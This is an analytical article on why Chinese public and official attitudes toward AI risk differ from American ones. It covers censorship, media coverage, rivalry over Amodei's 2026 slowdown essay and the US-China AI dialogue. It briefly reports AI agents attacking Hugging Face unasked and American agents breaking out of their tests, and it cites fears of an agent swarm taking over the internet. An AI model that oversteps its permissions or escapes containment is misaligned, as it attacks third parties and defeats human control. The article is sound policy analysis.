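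The government puts more direct pressure on employers, reportedly warning companies, particularly in technology, not to cut jobs openly, according to The Next Web. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) describes firms that must adopt AI without visibly pushing out so many workers that they threaten social stability. Keeping layoffs quiet works better than deleting complaints because, if no large company announces that it is replacing staff with AI, workers who lose their jobs one at a time may not realise how many others are in the same position.

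The internet regulator also runs a broader campaign against "pessimistic and negative sentiments". It covers posts, comments, hashtags and live streams, according to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025), and state television's list of negative content includes mockery of "bizarre bosses". Index on Censorship describes the censors' new target as "gloomy emotions". Yet a year later Global Times was printing the news that everyone might be dead by 2030, which a ban on gloom should cover if taken literally. This is probably because a joke about bosses can unite thousands of annoyed employees against people they see every day, while a warning about superintelligence doesn't turn their anger on anyone nearby.

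In China, organising around concerns about AI is harder than voicing them individually. The country doesn't permit independent labour unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Yaqiu Wang adds that it has no independent network of digital rights groups, parents' organisations, investigative journalists and public-interest lawyers that could together challenge the state and the big companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter asking their government for rules to slow the technology down. One engineer at DeepSeek could publish his own worries about AI, but a thousand Chinese engineers would take a far bigger risk if they made a joint demand of their government.

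Complaints can influence policy even after they are deleted, because officials have to read what they remove. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, observes that a tight censorship system keeps the Party closely informed about what makes people angry or afraid. Even without a union, workers therefore have some influence over how the Party handles dangers they have already noticed, but this does little to address a danger that hardly anyone is angry about yet.

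### Whether coverage changes minds

There is little research on media effects, and most of it predates ChatGPT. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) summarises two relevant studies. One, by Curran, Sun and Hong (2019), compared 27 Chinese and 30 American newspaper articles about the 2016 match in which Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The Chinese articles more often portrayed AlphaGo as non-threatening.

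This fits the idea that Chinese newspapers make AI look safe, but the study is small. If the articles are treated as samples of each country's coverage, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't measure what readers came to believe. And AlphaGo was harmless, so a reassuring article about it was accurate.

Cui and Wu (2019) studied Chinese people's attitudes to a few uses of AI. People who used the media more saw greater benefits in AI, but media use had no such link with perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues suggest that favourable coverage in government-controlled media might explain this. People who already like AI may also choose to read more about it, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

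Cui and Wu also found that the media had less influence on people for whom the technology was personally relevant. A commuter can form an opinion of facial recognition by using it at the subway gate, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence. If the finding applies to superintelligence, which Cui and Wu did not test, the media should have more influence on opinion about it than about most kinds of AI.

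Official reassurance may shape opinion more than deleting content does. According to The New York Times, some Chinese parents have said in interviews that they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not allow the models to produce anything harmful. A parent with this belief could read Hubinger's estimate in Global Times, accept it, and attribute the danger to poor government in the United States.

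The Western press is not a neutral standard for comparison either, because fear attracts readers. Six hours after the first article on Coxon, Axios published *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times published *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), which covered nuclear winter, bioweapons and runaway AI. It quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, who calls such arguments "sci-fi" and says they help the laboratories recruit. Brauner and colleagues cite Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), who analysed headlines in major newspapers and found that they became more negative about AI after ChatGPT's launch. Operators of Chinese commercial accounts want clicks too, and AI Era's doomsday headline was as lurid as the one in Axios.

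### How much censorship can explain

Duff estimates that Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay probably had over a million readers. A million readers would be less than 0.1% of China's population, so the estimate doesn't show that the average Chinese adult has heard of the scenario. But engineers, officials and students are the most likely to read such coverage, which makes ignorance a weak explanation for their views. Many students at Tsinghua and Peking University already expected AI to surpass people and still saw no threat to humanity. Ignorance has also become a weaker explanation for the wider public's views since Global Times and Guangming Online began carrying the warnings.

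Censorship explains much more about why China has no visible movement against AI than about why its public is optimistic. Yaqiu Wang argues that people are quiet because the state controls them, not because they consent, and she is persuasive about the lack of unions, lawyers and campaigners to organise opposition. But their absence doesn't tell us what people would demand if they were free to organise. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* traces the optimism to memories of poverty and national humiliation, and to a conviction that nobody can resist technological progress. People with those memories might have welcomed AI under a free press too. If the restrictions were lifted, the first protests would probably be about lay-offs and car crashes rather than losing control of superintelligent AI.

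Over time, the restrictions could still limit fear of losing control of AI. American readers heard about Coxon's warning from his colleagues and then from senators who wanted new laws, which gave newspapers more reasons to return to the subject. A Chinese reader frightened by the same warning had no campaign to join and would probably not hear of the danger again until another American resigned. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

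## How politics and rivalry with the United States shape these attitudes

In an essay published on Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. By Monday, one Chinese state newspaper had called the essay a "Cold War playbook", another had called it a "coordinated play", and the foreign ministry had complained of "fearmongering". Also on Monday, a Chinese standards body released a document about the danger that worried Amodei most.

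In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI was helping to build its successors, and this had made progress much faster since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work among their staff, firms in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, but he did not propose a halt.

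Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both backed Anthropic's CEO, but on different points. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

### Why a slowdown looked like containment

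*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same essay Amodei called on Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking machinery out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese firms' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

If American AI companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before, the Chinese companies catch up in a year. If chip controls also cut the Chinese companies to half speed, they never catch up. Someone who fears superintelligence can sincerely want both the slowdown and the controls, because a secure lead gives the leader time to work on safety. A Chinese official is more likely to notice that the Americans would be setting the pace for both countries, and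 that China would stay second.

Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese open-source models.

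China Daily accused the three American executives of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper compared the proposal to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison was partly unfair, because Amodei had written that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But the complaint about the rules was reasonable, because China would join after American companies had settled the terms.

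Chinese commentators who say that American companies use China to get what they want from Washington can point to Western sources. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from the day after Trump's inauguration, in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic had urged America and its allies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Western news site The Decoder had already used the phrase "Cold War playbook" in a June headline about an earlier essay by Amodei.

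Days before the essay came out, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry replied that the United States wanted to dominate AI. Stan presents the ministry's criticism as a response to Amodei, while KPBS links it to the agencies' accusation. If KPBS is right, fewer parts of the Chinese government responded to the essay than Stan's account suggests.

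House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected any moratorium on AI, saying America would lose its edge over China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw both Johnson's position and Amodei's call to slow down as forms of containment. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This argument is of little use because it treats both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as evidence of containment, so no American policy could count against it.

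Two days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made a better argument, pointing out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. That was a fair test of their sincerity, but they did not entirely fail it. According to Puel, Altman had announced that OpenAI was suspending its stock market listing.

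### The risk and the people who warn about it

Amodei may have wanted to protect Anthropic's market, and his competitors may have agreed for the same reason, but their motives don't affect whether an AI system can escape human control. Anyone can examine the attack on Hugging Face without trusting Amodei.

Chinese institutions were examining the same problem. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, an update to the AI Safety Governance Framework released on Monday said that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement". It said people should watch whether the speed and direction of AI might exceed "human anticipation and control". The 2025 version had raised the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence but didn't explain what would cause it. The update gave recursive self-improvement as the cause, which was also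 Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

The drafters must have finished before they could read his essay, so they were not copying it. The update also does not contradict the foreign ministry. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not discuss whether AI could escape control. Even the Global Times editorial with the "Cold War playbook" line used the danger to argue about who should manage it. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the editorial said that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

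Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI that Sunday, the day after Amodei's essay. It appeared in the internet regulator's magazine, so he had almost certainly written it earlier. KPBS reports that he accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. He also named two American models as threats to China's critical infrastructure. Both men were most alarmed by AI in the other country's hands. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

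Most of Chen's argument would hold even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly, and so would Amodei's passages on China, though not the rest of his essay. In *The Race to What?*, an American criticism of Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide its contest with China. A Chinese reader could ask Chen the same question about China.

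An American leader could test how much of Beijing's hostility was about chip export controls by proposing a slowdown without them. If Beijing still refused, its objection to containment would look like an excuse. Nobody as prominent as Amodei has tried this. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again proposed coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls", and wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

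An American might fear that dropping the controls would give away the lead. People disagree about whether caution would reduce a lead by much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. That argument is about greater concern for safety, though, and a deliberate slowdown would presumably reduce the lead more.

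### A dialogue with two names

The two governments kept talking throughout the quarrel. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says Trump's state visit to China in May made their dealings over AI more pragmatic. China Daily's hostile editorial ended by recommending the planned talks on AI safety, arguing that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

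Trump then hosted Xi for a summit on 24 September. The next day, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters and Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to that name. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, published on 26 September, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence" but did not adopt the term itself.

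Calling the dialogue one about AI rather than superintelligence has practical advantages for China, so the choice doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing doesn't believe in superintelligence. The broader name lets Chinese diplomats raise chip controls, open models and the needs of poorer countries, which would be off topic in a dialogue about superintelligence. Beijing may also not have wanted to adopt a slogan of Trump's. He used the same two words a few days later for his voluntary accord with American companies. That accord covers ordinary internal controls and audits, so Trump's wording doesn't show that Washington was thinking about machines beyond human control.

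The incident channel matters more than the name. If agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face got into Chinese computers, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. Both governments can want such a channel even if they disagree about everything else in Amodei's essay. It is also the easiest kind of cooperation, because neither country has to build anything more slowly or let foreigners inspect its laboratories.

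Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after *Qiushi* published its warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The timing suggests Beijing may have wanted to prepare its own officials for further talks, or to show the Americans that it took the subject seriously. A Chinese-language theory journal suits the first purpose better, though American analysts do read it. The editors may also just have had the article ready. Neither the hotline nor the article committed China to slowing down. Trump had called the demand for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

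### Why the public is so calm

The rivalry helps explain what officials and newspapers say about AI, but not why many ordinary Chinese people like it. Ipsos found Chinese respondents far more positive about AI than Americans months before ChatGPT was released. Researchers have offered several explanations for the difference, which can be tested by looking at other countries.

Enthusiasm for AI is common in Asia. In the 2022 Ipsos poll that put China first, 71 per cent of Indians said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. In a later Ipsos poll, reported in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, 80 per cent of Indonesians and 77 per cent of Thais said the same, close to China's 83 per cent and about double the American 39 per cent. The Indian, Indonesian and Thai samples probably skew towards urban, educated people, as the Chinese one does.

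People in India and Indonesia are about as optimistic about AI as people in China, even though both countries hold competitive elections and their journalists can criticise AI far more freely. So a country doesn't need China's censorship to be this optimistic, though censorship could still raise the Chinese figure. Finding a heavily censored country whose people dislike AI would help show that censorship can't produce optimism by itself.

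If **rising living standards** are the cause, optimism should be high wherever life has improved quickly, whatever the political system, and lower in countries that have long been rich. India and Indonesia fit this pattern, as does Japan, which is rich and slow-growing and whose results in the 2022 poll were much closer to those of the United States than to China's. Life in China improved exceptionally fast. Asterisk notes that the country had 1 million private cars in 1992 and almost 10 million in 2002, and that it had no high-speed railway in 2003 but 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. People who lived through this have good reason to expect the next technology to improve their lives too.

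Saudi Arabia fits less well, because it was just behind China in the 2022 poll, at 76 per cent, although its living standards have risen much less steeply in recent decades. Its government restricts speech and promotes AI heavily, so politics may explain part of the Saudi figure.

Good experience with railways is also a poor guide to superintelligence, which might resist human control in a way railways can't. Growth can explain why people expect to benefit from AI. It explains their calm about losing control only if they extend the same confidence to superintelligence, and the polls don't cover that question.

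**Fear of being left behind** could produce the same answers from people who are much less happy. In the late 1990s, China's government restructured its state industries, and more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In one industrial district of Shenyang, in the northeast, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. Many had also relied on their work unit for housing, medical care and schools. Officials described the reform as painful but unavoidable. The anthropologist Xiang Biao says that people came to see each new opportunity as the "last bus", which they had to catch or be stranded for good. Asterisk applies this idea to AI, noting that over 250,000 people paid for rudimentary AI courses in 2023 because they were terrified of becoming obsolete.

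If this is right, we would expect Chinese people to take up AI quickly, call it beneficial and also worry about their jobs, and they do all three. We would also expect them to ignore official warnings about risky software if everyone else is installing it, as people did with OpenClaw. But Ipsos found people in China relatively hopeful about AI's effect on the job market, which doesn't fit a terrified population. The lay-offs also can't be necessary for optimism, since Indians are optimistic without having gone through them.

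A regional survey could show whether Chinese optimism about AI comes from prosperity or from fear of being left behind. According to Asterisk, while the northeast's economy collapsed, the Pearl River Delta in the south grew rich, its output rising almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. If prosperity is the source, southerners should be clearly more positive about AI. If fear is the source, northeasterners might use AI as eagerly as southerners but be much more anxious about it.

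The last-bus mentality would also affect how people think about losing control, because someone who believes nobody can stop AI may see little point in worrying about where it is going. Asterisk argues that Americans who call for a pause assume people can still steer the technology, while the Chinese workers of the 1990s had no such option.

**Trust in the state to regulate** is a natural explanation for why parents let their children use AI toys that they assume the government has checked. It implies that people who trust their government more should fear AI less. Americans fit this pattern, since they are unusually distrustful of their government on AI and unusually gloomy about AI. The crowds who installed OpenClaw fit less well, because people who relied on the government's judgement would not have installed it. They may trust the state to prevent disasters without doing what it asks.

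Trust in the government is hard to measure in China because people may not answer questions about it honestly. That trust can also disappear. Asterisk quotes a laid-off miner who had believed in the government and the Party and "didn't have the slightest idea" that his enterprise would take advantage of him. If millions of people lost their jobs to AI, trust in the state might fall just when the government needed it.

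Traditional culture does not easily explain China's enthusiasm for AI, though it is a popular explanation. Some analysts contrast Chinese "Star Trek" optimism with a Western mood closer to *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. But Japan shares much of China's traditional culture and is far less enthusiastic, while India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia share little of it and are nearly as enthusiastic as China. Culture also tends to change slowly, whereas the Chinese figure rose nine points in a few years.

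Chinese popular culture also shows mixed feelings about technology. In January 2026, state media tried to promote AI and robots by remaking "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that celebrated Windows 98, as "New Bot". The remake was not a hit, and Asterisk reports that people kept listening to the original and left comments lamenting that such an optimistic time would never return.

### Why leaders say less about losing control

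The Chinese elite know more about AI than the public and have different reasons for what they say about it.

Chinese leaders rely on AI for growth, so they are likely to welcome precautions that let development continue and resist any that delay it. This fits their record well, as they have approved monitoring, emergency plans and standards, and none of them has proposed a pause. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces this attitude to China's founding AI strategy, which presents AI as a means to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". By contrast, the EU's AI Act starts from the harm AI might do. Introducing Di in *China's AI Strategy*, Rebecca Arcesati writes of Xi's "messianic belief that AI can fix all the country's problems".

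America's leaders also rely on AI for growth, and Trump is no keener on a pause than Xi. Economic dependence explains why neither government slows down, but not why American executives warn more about losing control of AI than Chinese executives do, even though American companies would lose far more money in a slowdown.

Attitudes may depend on the kind of AI each country hopes will bring growth. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist, thinks Americans are chasing the "singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, while China prefers specialised systems that pay for themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* similarly contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. An official who mostly hears about AI in factories and hospitals will seldom have reason to ask whether it might seize power.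 He may still be pessimistic about its other effects. Di, for example, worries about unemployment, inequality and social conflict. By 2026, however, the contrast between the two countries was less accurate than it had been a few years earlier, because Alibaba's chief executive wanted to build superintelligence and Zhipu had raised billions of yuan for self-improving AI.

**The Party's concern for its own control** suggests that officials would fear AI mainly as a political threat, but the evidence is mixed. Chen's article supports this view, as does Puel, who writes that the Party worries mainly about losing control of the political process. The *Qiushi* article on human survival and the framework's passage on recursive self-improvement do not support it, because the dangers they describe don't depend on who governs China.

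But a wish to control everything could also make the Party more afraid of losing control of AI, so the explanation fits whether the Party is alarmed or indifferent. A more useful, narrower version is that political security will probably take priority when it competes with technical safety for staff and enforcement. So far it has, since the regulator can refuse to register a chatbot because of its answers but has only general guidelines for agents that evade their users' control.

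If Chinese leaders are quiet because Chinese models trail the frontier, they should become more worried as those models improve, and the companies with the best models should worry first. Something like this happened in 2026. Qi cites Stanford's latest AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The framework's new passage and the *Qiushi* article appeared that autumn, and Zhipu's co-founder gave a warning about human oversight of self-improving AI.

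However, American agents also broke out of their tests that summer, and people in China who follow AI heard about it. Either cause could have produced the autumn's warnings. The 2025 framework had already made the loss-of-control scenario more alarming a year before those incidents. This is some evidence for a gradual change, whether it came from better Chinese models or from scientists who had been making the argument for years.

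The clearest test would come if a Chinese company took the lead in AI. Its executives could no longer leave the most dangerous experiments to Americans, and if they still said nothing about losing control, being behind would be a poor explanation for their silence. Beijing would also have the lead that Amodei thinks makes a slowdown feasible. It could propose one and find out whether Washington saw the proposal as anything other than an attempt to contain the United States.
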